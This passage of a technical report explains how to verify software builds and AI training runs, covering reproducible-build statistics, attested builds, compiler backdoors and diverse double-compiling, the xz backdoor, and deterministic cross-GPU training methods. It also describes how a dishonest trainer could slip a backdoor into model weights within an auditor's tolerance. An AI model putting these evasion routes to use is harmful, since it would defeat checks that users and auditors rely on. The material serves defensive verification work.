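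A wrong record of the tools can also prevent a match. Drexel and colleagues found this problem in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites. The packages' build script changed its own version number after the machine had installed the tools, so it specified a different version of one tool from the one used in the official build, and every rebuild failed.

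### How much software people can reproduce

Recent studies have measured reproducibility in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Drexel and colleagues report that 75.8% of Arch Linux packages were reproducible in November 2023, a figure from the Reproducible Builds project, which builds each package twice and compares the results. Drexel and colleagues also set up their own server to rebuild the packages that Arch distributes, but used it to find faults rather than to measure an overall rate. Arch's own *Reproducible status* page reports a match for 12,716 of 14,743 official packages, or 86.3%. The rate is 95.5% in the core collection, which contains the most essential packages.

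The largest study concerns Nix, a system that describes every package as a recipe with exact inputs. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection dated 2017 to 2023, and compared the results with the files Nix originally distributed. Between 69% and 91% matched, apart from a dip in June 2020. An update to pip, Python's standard package installer, caused the dip and reduced the match rate for Python packages to 6%. Over 99% of all the packages could be built, whether or not the result matched.

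Old Android apps are harder to rebuild. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) started with 18,904 app versions that had passed F-Droid's own test at some point since 2018. They recreated the four versions of Debian that F-Droid's build machines had used over that time and tried to build each app again. They could build 83.7% of them, and 94% of those still matched the originals, so about 79% of the sample passed. Missing libraries or other components caused three-quarters of the failed builds, and missing source code caused another 10%.

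These apps had all been reproducible before, so the 79% does not apply to F-Droid as a whole. Of the roughly 35,000 app versions with a test result, 16,263 had failed.

| Software | Method | Result | Independent verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch Linux (Drexel and colleagues) | Build current packages twice | 75.8% matched | At most three outside Arch |
| Nix (Malka and colleagues) | Rebuild old packages and compare with the original files | 69–91% matched, except in 2020 | No published count |
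| F-Droid (Nanni and colleagues) | Rebuild apps that had matched before | 83.7% built, and 94% of those matched | None for F-Droid's server |

Debian has gone furthest in enforcing reproducibility. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages would have to be reproducible to enter "testing", the branch that becomes the next release. The rule also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that maintainers can apply for exceptions.

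Reports of the announcement gave very different figures for the share of Debian packages that are reproducible. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* put it above 98%, while OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов*, a Russian news report, gave 75.7% for ordinary PC processors. Most of the gap comes from packages that didn't compile, which made up 21% of OpenNET's total. Only 3% compiled but didn't match, so about 96% of the packages that compiled were reproducible. Borisov's figure comes from a service that recreates the original build environment from Debian's records, which avoids many such failures.

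Programming-language registries do worse because package authors build the files on their own machines and often don't record how. Solarin and colleagues tested 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information. Among ordinary packages with a linked source repository, they completed 50.9% of the builds from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and 52.9% of those matched the published package. That is about 27% of the sample, compared with about 32% for Python's registry, 56% for Ruby's and 65% for Rust's. These figures count files as matching if they differed only in details such as timestamps or documentation. *No Snake Oil* (2026) counted only identical files and found matches for just 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds in two sets of Python packages.

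Rust's registry did best partly because its packages usually record the source revision they came from. Extra signed records of a package's origin helped much less than expected. Packages with such records passed far more often, but when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the records, the pass rate differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Developers who publish these records evidently also tend to have better-organised builds.

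### Who does the rebuilding

A high reproducibility rate protects users only if independent people rebuild the software. ArchWiki's *rebuilderd* lists five servers running rebuilderd, the program Arch uses for this. One belongs to Arch, and the link to another has been dead since March 2025. That leaves at most three independent servers, including one that Drexel and colleagues run at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts and one at New York University. The list doesn't show which are still working.

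F-Droid has two checks. If a developer marks an app as reproducible, F-Droid builds it from source and publishes it only if the result matches the developer's own file. This check compares builds from two independent parties. F-Droid also runs a verification server that rebuilds published apps, but Nanni and colleagues found that no outside organisation had yet set up such a server. Intruders who controlled both F-Droid's build machines and its verification server could make the results match.

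Nix users can send signed build results to Lila, a shared database that Reproducible Builds (2025) reported as newly launched in November 2025. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) reports more than 150,000 results from a small group of users but doesn't give the group's size. The number of independent builders matters more than the number of results, since one person with a fast server could submit all 150,000.

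Running a rebuilder is inexpensive. Drexel and colleagues use a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory, though building the largest Arch packages takes at least 32 GB. But little software uses the results. Malka and colleagues noted in 2025 that, with few exceptions, package managers couldn't check a download against the hashes of several independent builders. One exception is Trustix, which, according to *Nix: A Solution With Problems* (2026), compares results from several sources of Nix packages before trusting a file. Most users therefore can't yet carry out the last step of the procedure automatically.

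### Attested builds

An attested build takes place in secure hardware, which signs evidence of what it ran. Users can check the evidence in moments without repeating the build, and the build doesn't have to be deterministic.

Kettle, an open-source system from the company Confidential.ai, works this way (Arko and Asad, *Kettle*, 2026). It relies on a feature of some AMD and Intel server processors that encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) so that the server's owner can't read or alter that memory with software.

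1. The server starts a new virtual machine containing Kettle. As each component loads, from the firmware to Kettle itself, the processor hashes it together with the previous result. The final hash, called the measurement, depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.
2. Kettle downloads the source and its dependencies and checks them against the hashes in the project's records.
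3. It runs the build and writes a document listing the hashes of the source, dependencies, tools and finished files.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the hash of this document and a one-time number from the customer, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
5. The user checks the signature against the processor maker's public certificate, and then checks the measurement, the document and the finished file.

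Malware like that on SolarWinds's server couldn't have swapped a source file inside such a virtual machine. If the attackers had altered the virtual machine before it started, its measurement wouldn't have matched the expected value.

In return, users have to trust AMD or Intel, the processor's firmware and the secrecy of its signing keys. Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks by the server's owner, and these have become cheap. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads data passing between the processor and memory with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted signing keys from Intel processors, and an attacker with such keys could forge attestation reports. Users who rely on attestation therefore need to know who has physical access to the machine.

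Kettle also does not protect against malicious source code. If a dependency is malicious, Kettle records it accurately and then builds it into the program. The dependency might also interfere with Kettle itself, because the current version runs in the same virtual machine as the build, with no further barrier between them. Arko and Asad plan to add one.

Attestation doesn't remove the need for reproducible builds either. A user has to know which measurement a genuine copy of Kettle produces, so Arko and Asad make Kettle's own system image reproducible, which lets anyone rebuild it and calculate the measurement. With attestation, only one system image per release of Kettle has to be reproduced, instead of every program built with Kettle. If a program is itself reproducible, its publisher could run one attested build on an AMD processor and another on an Intel one and compare the files. An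 attacker would then have to defeat both companies' hardware.

### Why rebuilders can agree on a backdoored program

Pinning the tools makes every rebuilder use the same compiler as the publisher, often by downloading the same file. If that compiler contains a backdoor like Thompson's, each rebuilder gets the same backdoored program and all their hashes match. In Malka and colleagues' study of Nix, the compilers and other tools came from the same official server as the files being checked. The study was a good test of whether builds are deterministic, but it would not have detected a compromised compiler on that server.

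Rebuilders can't solve this by using different compilers. Two honest compilers normally translate the same source into different machine code, so the output files don't match even though the programs do the same thing.

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, gets around this by compiling twice. He uses the following names, in which s stands for source code and c for a compiler that can run:

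- cA is the compiler under test, and sA is its source code.
- cP is the parent compiler, which supposedly produced cA from sA, and sP is its source code.
- cT is the second compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler.

If compile(s, c) means the file that compiler c produces from source s, the test is:

stage1 = compile(sP, cT)

stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)

The tester then checks whether stage2 and cA are identical.

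### Why the second compiler can produce different code

Suppose the parent's source code has it translate "double x" as "add x to x", while the second compiler translates it as "shift the bits of x one place to the left", which gives the same answer. When the second compiler compiles the parent's source into stage1, any doubling that stage1 itself does will use shifts, whereas cP uses additions, so the two files differ.

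But stage1 and cP both came from sP, which specifies that doubling should become an addition, so both produce additions when they translate another program. Given sA, they should therefore produce identical files. The way the second compiler translates code affects how stage1 works internally, but not what it produces.

Now suppose that cA contains a backdoor that is not in sA. The backdoor came from cP, which was also tampered with. The tester never runs cP or cA, and stage1 comes from a different compiler, so stage2 contains only what sA specifies and won't match cA.

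The second compiler doesn't have to be deterministic, because stage1 doesn't have to match any other file. Even if the compiler produces a slightly different stage1 each time, every version should still translate sA the same way.

Many compilers are their own parents, in which case sP and sA are the same and the tester compiles one source twice. Wheeler's 2005 paper covered only such compilers. In that version, the tester also compiled sA with cA to check that the compiler reproduced itself. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation extended the method to compilers with a different parent.

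### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's dissertation includes a formal proof. Some of the proof's assumptions make a match trustworthy, and others ensure that untampered compilers will match.

A match proves that cA corresponds to its source only if the second compiler translates sP correctly, sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly, and the machines running the test do not alter the files or the comparison. To cause a false match, an attacker has to plant a backdoor in the second compiler that recognises sP and makes stage1 insert exactly the same malicious code as cP.

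An honest compiler will pass if cA was produced by compiling sA with the parent compiler, cP, and if cP does what its own source specifies. The parent also has to be deterministic, and its source has to be portable, meaning that the parent gives the same results whichever compiler built it. The tester has to use the original settings.

The test gives a false alarm if any condition that an honest compiler needs to pass is not met. An unmet condition for trusting a match is more serious, because a tampered compiler can then pass. A tester should therefore worry most about the choice of second compiler and the machines running the test, even though differences in settings will probably take longer to resolve.

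A match also doesn't show that the compiler is harmless. In 2016, programmers discovered that when Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 compiled a program, it added little-documented calls that collected usage data. Wheeler notes that his test wouldn't typically detect this. If Microsoft put the feature in the compiler's source, the compiler still matched that source.

### Wheeler's four demonstrations

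Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was tcc, a small C compiler, which he tested with the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The files didn't match at first. One cause was that tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces and left the other two bytes unset, so they contained whatever was already in memory. The files matched after he dealt with such problems.

He also tested two versions of a small Lisp compiler, one clean and one with a deliberate Thompson-style backdoor. Only the clean version matched. This was the only one of the four with an attack to detect.

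The fourth was GCC, with Intel's C compiler as the second compiler. The files matched, which showed that the method works on a large compiler that is in everyday use. Intel had written its compiler separately, so the same backdoor was unlikely to be in both.

The method's inventor ran these demonstrations and made or chose all four cases. They show that the test is practical but can't show how often real compilers contain backdoors. The bigger practical obstacle is that the test needs a second compiler, and some languages have only one. Rust had this problem until a programmer wrote mrustc, a separate compiler in C++ that can compile the official one.

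### Starting from a program small enough to read

Bootstrapping avoids having to trust an existing compiler. It starts with a program small enough for a person to check every byte, and uses it to build a slightly more capable one. Each program then builds the next, ending with a modern compiler.

Guix, a Linux distribution similar to Nix, completed such a chain in 2023, starting from a 357-byte program called hex0. This program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores comments and writes the corresponding bytes. Its source is a list of its bytes with comments explaining each instruction, so a reader with a processor manual can check all of it by hand.

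The next programs add labels and then named instructions, which make longer programs practical to write. Those lead to a very simple C compiler and then to Mes, which can compile a modified version of tcc. That version compiles an old version of GCC, and a series of newer GCC versions follows. Every step after the first 357 bytes starts from readable source.

Somebody still has to read that source, which is far longer than 357 bytes. An attacker could hide a backdoor in one of the old compilers in the middle of the chain, where few people look. The chain runs on an existing processor and operating system. Guix also ran the build steps with a ready-made program of about 25 MB, which was much larger than the starting program and which nobody could check by hand.

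A compiler bootstrapped from hex0 makes a good second compiler for Wheeler's diverse double-compiling test, because it shares little history with the compiler under test. Kettle's developers also build their releases with a toolchain bootstrapped from source.

Mes passed a test like Wheeler's in 2019. Developers built it on Guix, NixOS and Debian with three different major versions of GCC and got the same file each time. But because all three compilers came from the same project, a backdoor passed down through GCC versions for years could have affected them all. Using a compiler from another project as well would have made the test stronger.

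### The xz backdoor

Even a bootstrapped compiler will build a backdoor into a program if the source it receives contains one. In 2024, attackers added a backdoor this way to xz, a compression library that most Linux distributions include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for over two years and become a maintainer who could publish releases.

The malicious machine code was hidden in two files in the public repository that looked like damaged or compressed data for testing the library. The script that activated the code wasn't in the repository because Jia Tan added it only to the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that distributions usually download. An altered copy of a standard build file in those archives started the script. It sat among many files that build tools generate automatically, which maintainers expect to differ from the repository.

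When a distribution built xz from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to the library. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads this library, and the backdoor let anyone with the attackers' private key run commands on those systems. The script acted only when a 64-bit Linux PC was building a Debian-style or Red Hat-style package.

Releases with the backdoor appeared in February and March 2024 and reached the test versions of several distributions, including Debian and Fedora. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it on a Debian machine in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

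Whether a rebuild would have exposed the backdoor depends on where the rebuilder got the source and what kind of system did the building:

| What the rebuilder compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Debian's package with a rebuild from the same release archive | Match, and both contain the backdoor |
| The release archive with a new archive made from the repository | Mismatch, but harmless generated files may differ too |
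| Debian's package with a rebuild on Debian from the repository | Mismatch, because only Debian's package contains the backdoor |
| A build from the archive with one from the repository, both on NixOS | Match, because the script stays inactive on NixOS |

A normal rebuild uses the same release archive as the distribution, so its output would have matched the backdoored package. For the same reason, Debian's 2026 rule wouldn't have stopped that package. Julien Malka, who led the Nix study, has proposed building such packages from both the archive and the repository and comparing the results. This would have exposed the backdoor if the builds were run on a system the attackers were targeting and otherwise matched.

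Projects can also make the release archive reproducible, or stop using separate archives and have distributions build directly from the repository. Attackers would then have to put the activating script in the repository too. Every honest rebuild would include the script and match, so source reviewers would have to find it. They had already missed the two test files, which had been in the xz repository for about five weeks when Freund published his discovery.

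## Making two training runs give identical weights

An auditor who repeats a training run on another type of chip will normally get slightly different weights, even if the trainer was honest and both used the same code, data and seed. These differences come mostly from how the chips do arithmetic, whereas differences between software builds come from details such as timestamps, which a publisher can remove.

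### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, uses a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. After each calculation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. One common 16-bit format keeps 11 binary digits, so near 65,000 it can store only every 32nd whole number.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in this format with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

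(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The sum in the second pair of brackets should be −65,503. The format has no such number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which a chip calculates each entry of the result by multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding the products. A GPU splits this work among many processing units and then combines their partial sums. The split depends on the chip and on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Nvidia's software chooses kernels based on the chip's design and the shape of the matrices, with no guarantee that two designs will use the same one. Some software also times several kernels and uses the fastest.

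Different chips can give different results even when they run the same kernel. Nvidia's GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, and the company does not document exactly how they round. Badash and colleagues worked it out by experiment. On Ampere chips, a tensor core adds the first eight of 16 products to the running total and then adds the other eight. On the newer Hopper chips, it adds all 16 at once.

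Suppose the first two products are 1 and −1, the ninth is 2⁻²⁸ and the rest are zero. An Ampere chip should get 0 from the first group, then add 2⁻²⁸ and return 2⁻²⁸. A Hopper chip lines up all the products with the largest one and keeps about 25 binary digits, so it loses the 2⁻²⁸ and returns 0, even though both chips are working as designed.

### How a rounding difference grows

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference between two runs carries over and can grow. As a hypothetical example, a difference of one part in ten million that grew by 1% per step would reach one part in a hundred after about 1,160 steps.

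In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, for 200 steps on each of two chips, an AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200. Both runs used the same starting weights and data, but each used the chip maker's own matrix software. The loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, differed from the first step. On educational web pages, the median gap was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. On source code, the median was 1.19% and the largest was 20%.

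These runs used MXFP4, a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper but more sensitive to rounding. In another test, Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, which changed 18 times as many of the model's predictions in MXFP4 as in a 16-bit format.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) note in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that models trained on different GPUs can be about equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions. But an auditor who compares the models' hashes will see only that the hashes differ.

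### What both runs have to share

| What to fix | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | The order changes with the number of GPUs | Define one numbered sequence of examples |
| Random values | Different chips turn the same seed into different numbers | Calculate each value from the seed and its position |
| Software versions | An update brings different kernels | Record and install exact versions |
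| Kernels | The software picks whichever kernel is fastest | Fix the choice and exclude kernels that add in a varying order |
| Batch layout | Splitting a batch differently changes the partial sums | Record how many examples each GPU handles at a time |
| Communication | The network software changes the order in which it combines results from different GPUs | Fix the order |
| Rounding rules | Chips treat tiny numbers and combined operations differently | Impose one rule on every chip |

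Two training runs with the same seed can still draw different random numbers if they use different types of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues gave five types of GPU the same seed and found that PyTorch produced identical lists of random numbers only when the lists had 40,960 values or fewer. With one more value, the list from one of the older GPUs differed from the others. The researchers solved this by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

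In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a training run built to fix everything in the table. They cut the training text into numbered windows whose order depends only on the seed and the list of source files. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 in a cluster of eight, but both clusters process it in the same training step.

Donaghy and colleagues' rounding rules address small differences in chip arithmetic that can make two runs produce different weights. A chip can calculate a × b + c by rounding only at the end or by also rounding after the multiplication, and the results can differ. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so the team made all the other chips do the same. They also replaced every division in their averages with multiplication by a precomputed reciprocal, because processors and Nvidia GPUs can differ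 in the last digit when they divide.

On a single type of chip, making two runs identical is mostly a matter of settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a popular program for running language models, tells users to turn on the training framework's deterministic mode, fix the communication method and remove one version of an attention kernel. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats fixing the seed as a separate goal from getting bit-for-bit identical results, which an auditor needs when comparing hashes.

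Two training runs on identical hardware can be made to match with little slowdown. Rhyner and colleagues cite a reported slowdown of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for training large models. Deterministic training is also practical at the largest scale. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system that trained DeepSeek-V4, one of the leading Chinese models, is deterministic from end to end. Developers have their own reasons to want matching runs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, who include engineers at ByteDance, use bit-for-bit comparison in *OpGuard* to find bugs and hardware glitches in large training runs.

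### Identical chips or different ones

Someone checking a Bitcoin key can use two completely different computers, because any correct program derives the same key from the same dice rolls. An auditor of a training run can get matching weights more easily when the two computers are alike, but a match is more convincing when they are different.

If the auditor uses the same type of GPU as the trainer, honest runs can match exactly, but so can two runs that share a flaw in the chip, its firmware or its kernels. A match on another company's GPU would rule out most of these flaws, but honest runs on different companies' GPUs don't match by default, so the auditor can't tell from a mismatch whether the trainer cheated.

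Whether to use identical or different chips also depends on whom the auditor suspects. A trainer who secretly adds data will normally fail a check on identical chips, because the auditor's run won't include that data. Different chips matter more if the trainer may be a victim, for example of a backdoor in the GPU or its software.

### Following the trainer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues developed an early method for making different chips produce the same results. The results first differ in their last digits, so both parties calculate with more digits than the finished model needs and regularly round off the extra ones. This usually removes the differences.

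Rounding alone fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two numbers that the shorter format can store. In one of their examples, the chip adds 10.02, about 13.162813 and 0.2. The total is about 23.382813, and the nearest numbers in the 16-bit format are 23.375 and 23.390625. The halfway point is 23.3828125, so a tiny error in the sum determines which way it rounds. The order of addition therefore changes the 16-bit result, even though the chip does the sum in 32 bits.

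The solution is for the trainer to keep a log of such decisions:

1. The trainer and auditor agree on the data order, random values and settings. To produce a 32-bit model, both of them calculate in 64 bits.
2. The trainer rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, both when the model makes its predictions and when the software works out how to adjust the weights.
3. For each number near a halfway point, the trainer logs whether it was rounded up or down. For all other numbers, the log says "ignore".
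4. The auditor repeats the run on another chip and rounds in the same places. If the log gives a direction and the auditor's number would go the other way, the auditor follows the log.
5. Both hash the weights at agreed intervals and compare the hashes.

Suppose for simplicity that the shorter format stores only whole numbers. The trainer's chip calculates 7.4999 and rounds it down to 7, while the auditor's chip calculates 7.5001, which would round up to 8. The log records that the trainer rounded down, so the auditor also uses 7.

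The "ignore" entries prevent a different error. If the trainer gets 7.0001 and the auditor gets 6.9999, ordinary rounding gives 7 for both. But the trainer rounded down, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 6. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its value is more than a set distance from the rounded value, and logs "ignore" otherwise. This works only if the chips' results never differ by more than a known amount, which Srivastava and colleagues estimated by testing each type of layer on different GPUs.

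They tried the method on every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch for 100 passes through 50,000 pictures. They also took a version of the language model GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and trained it further on 1.1 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Shakespeare. The weights matched exactly in every pairing. When the auditor rounded but did not follow the log, the models' weights diverged.

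| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trainer's time per step | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Auditor's time per step | 31 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Log per step, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step, packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Average corrections per step | 25 | 21 |

Packing saves space because each log entry has three possible values. Five entries have 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and one byte can store 256.

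The auditor used this log to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, at most 0.000009% of the entries, but the trainer can't predict which entries an auditor will need. By these figures, the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would need roughly 7.5 terabytes of logs. Rounding more heavily, to 27 bits or fewer, removed the need for corrections in these tests but slowed training.

The GPT-2 model in the experiments was tiny even by the standards of 2024, and models have grown since. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many GPUs for later work. The table measures slowdowns against training without rounding or logging, so they may not include the extra time needed for 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than 32-bit arithmetic on all three GPUs. Large training runs now save money by using 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a method that needs extra digits gives up part of that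 saving. The auditor also has to consider whether the trainer manipulated the log.

### Fixing the order of arithmetic

Another approach is to write kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The simplest version makes the order independent of the batch size. When a GPU has only a few rows to process, an ordinary kernel may split each sum into more parts to keep all the processing units busy. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same split for any number of rows, even if that leaves some units idle.

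*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* puts the loss of speed in matrix multiplication at about 20%. Complete programs can slow down more. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of 1.6 to 2.1 times for the kernels that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published in 2025. They list a slowdown of 22% to 63% for a later set that also lets the user split a model across different numbers of GPUs. Neither set gives identical results on different companies' chips, because the chips still round differently.

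The company Gensyn is building a network of independently owned GPUs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes its system for settling disputes between parties who ran the same training and got different results. The system relies on RepOps, a library of operations that perform every floating-point calculation in the same order on every supported chip. Large matrix multiplications took less than 30% longer than with standard software, and running or training a Llama model with one billion parameters took about 60% longer on an Nvidia A100.

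Gensyn then used RepOps for a complete training run. Donaghy and colleagues trained its 1.61-billion-parameter model, OPEN-1B, on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 steps and just under 30 days. The company published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program that can repeat any step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary PC processor, an ARM processor or an Apple computer.

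The run was much slower than normal training. Standard PyTorch processed tokens 6.8 times as fast on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times as fast on six machines, where ordinary training loses more time to communication. These figures exclude hashing the full training state, which added about six seconds to every step. The slowdown was far larger than Verde's 60%, probably because the baseline in the later comparison was a well-optimised program that makes full use of the tensor cores.

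Training OPEN-1B would have been even slower without 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter and the tensor cores can work at full speed. With a 16-bit floating-point format, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. But the 8-bit format affected the model, whose loss came to differ by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit version trained with ordinary software.

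The slow speed also limited how much data Gensyn could use. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, was trained on ten times as many tokens as OPEN-1B and averages 61.5 on ten benchmarks, compared with 50.1 for OPEN-1B.

### Adding without rounding

Fixing the order of additions doesn't help if chips round differently at each step. Rhyner and colleagues avoid both problems with CertiSum, which delays rounding until a sum is complete. The exact total is the same in any order and on any chip, so the final rounded value is too.

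Exact sums are normally slow to compute, but MXFP4 makes many of them easy. Each number in this format is one of 15 simple values, such as 0.5, 3 or −6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 neighbours. The products in a sum are therefore all whole multiples of some small unit. Both companies' chips add them up in a 32-bit format that can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum can exceed that limit or need rounding, so the fast built-in method gives the exact answer.

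CertiSum checks this condition without calculating each product separately. For example, the rows (3, −1, 4) and (2, 5, −1) give the products 6, −5 and −4, whose sizes add up to 15. CertiSum makes a quicker estimate by adding the sizes in the first row, which gives 8, and multiplying by the largest size in the second row, which is 5. The resulting estimate, 40, is too high, but an estimate made this way is never lower than the total of the products' sizes, so the sum is safe if the estimate is below the limit. The software calculates the total and largest size once for each row and uses them in every multiplication that involves the row.

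If the quick estimate is too high, CertiSum tries tighter ones and then recalculates the sum with a slower, exact method. On educational web pages, 99.2% of the results fit in the 24 binary digits available. CertiSum always uses exact methods for attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, and for nearly all the multiplications that determine how to change the weights.

With CertiSum, the runs on AMD and Nvidia chips that had diverged at the first step gave identical losses for all 200 steps, on both types of text. The final weights and the rest of the training state also matched. In another test, on AMD hardware, Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and how the GPUs divided the work every 40 steps. The result still matched a run on one GPU, whereas ordinary MXFP4 training diverged at step 41, right after the first change.

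CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary MXFP4 training on larger batches, and up to 77.3% longer on smaller ones. On the larger batches that fitted in memory, it was at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. Speed depends on the data, because the mix of numbers affects how many sums fail the quick check. Steps took 16% to 22% longer on source code than on web pages.

The guarantee holds only if tensor cores keep every digit that the 32-bit format can store. If a core dropped some of them, CertiSum would accept a rounded sum as exact. Rhyner and colleagues say that users have to check every type of chip for this. They developed the method for MXFP4 and expect it to suit several related formats, but each format needs its own kernels.

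### Imitating a GPU on another processor

All these methods require the trainer to use special software. Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, lets the trainer keep the ordinary kernels. The auditor instead uses it to reproduce the arithmetic of the GPU's tensor cores on a CPU.

Researchers worked out Nvidia's undocumented arithmetic rules by running small matrix multiplications on the chips and examining the results. In one test, they added 1, −1 and a tiny number, and kept halving the tiny number until it vanished from the result. This showed how many digits the chip keeps while adding. Other tests revealed the order of addition and showed that the tensor cores cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

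The resulting simulators cover three generations of Nvidia chips and number formats of 8 and 16 bits. They matched the real chips bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 blocks, and Badash and colleagues report the same success with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. They also give a short calculation that comes out as 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, even though they conclude that tensor cores of these two generations have the same structure. The surrounding software may cause the difference.

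Hawkeye avoids the choice between identical and different chips by letting another company's processor check an Nvidia GPU. Suppose a backdoor in the GPU changes the result only for one rare combination of inputs. The random tests used to build the simulator would almost certainly miss that combination, so the simulator would follow the normal rules and give a different answer when the combination occurred. But the simulator would copy a flaw that affects every calculation as if it were part of the design, so the check would miss it.

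The main obstacle is speed. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. At that rate, the calculations in one typical step of OPEN-1B would take roughly half a year. An auditor could check selected multiplications but not a whole run. Badash and colleagues haven't yet built Hawkeye into a complete model, and operations such as attention still need similar analysis.

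### Accepting small differences

An auditor can also accept weights that are close enough instead of requiring identical ones. Some evidence supports this approach. Srivastava and colleagues measured the distance between the weights in ten pairs of models, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Models trained on different GPUs were 1.1 apart on average, while models that saw the same data in a different order were 133.2 apart. With a tolerance of 2, an auditor in that setting could easily detect that a trainer had used the wrong data order.

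But a careful attacker could avoid such a large difference by training the model honestly and then changing the weights by less than the tolerance. In a model with 23 million weights, a tolerance of 2 would allow a change of 0.0004 in every weight, or 0.2 in each of 100 chosen weights. Nobody can tell from the distance alone whether such a change is harmless. Srivastava and colleagues cite several demonstrations that a dishonest trainer can fool a check that compares weights approximately.

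The problem gets worse if the auditor checks a long run in segments, starting each one from the trainer's own checkpoint. The attacker can then use the full tolerance again in every segment. With a tolerance of 0.01, an attacker who pushed the weights in the same direction in 1,000 segments could move them by 10. Repeating the whole run from the beginning would prevent this, but differences between honest runs would have more time to grow, so the auditor would need a wider tolerance.

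Comparing the loss instead of the weights is an even weaker check. The AMD and Nvidia runs without CertiSum were both honest, but an auditor would have had to allow a 20% gap in loss for every step to pass. A tolerance is therefore reasonable for catching a trainer who skipped much of the work or used the wrong data, but not for ruling out a backdoor.

### The largest exact matches so far

| Method | Hardware | Largest test | Cost |
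|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic settings | Identical GPUs | Leading models such as DeepSeek-V4 | About 2% in Megatron Core |
| Rounding log | Three Nvidia GPUs | 117 million parameters | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times slower, auditor 1.3–1.7 times |
| Fixed order (RepOps) | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, PC and ARM processors | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 5.2–6.8 times slower |
| Exact sums (CertiSum) | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | Eight billion parameters, 200 steps | 12–77% slower than ordinary 4-bit training |
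| Simulation (Hawkeye) | Nvidia GPUs and an ordinary processor | Single matrix multiplications | None for the trainer, 41–53 seconds per large multiplication for the auditor |

Of these methods, CertiSum has produced identical results on different companies' chips for the largest model, which has eight billion parameters. Rhyner and colleagues also timed a model with 14 billion parameters, but only on AMD hardware. Each cross-company run covered about 820,000 tokens, whereas OPEN-1B's run covered nearly half a million times as many. The runs on four GPUs divided the work so that no sum was spread over several chips. Rhyner and colleagues tested the harder case, in which sums are spread over several chips, only on AMD GPUs.

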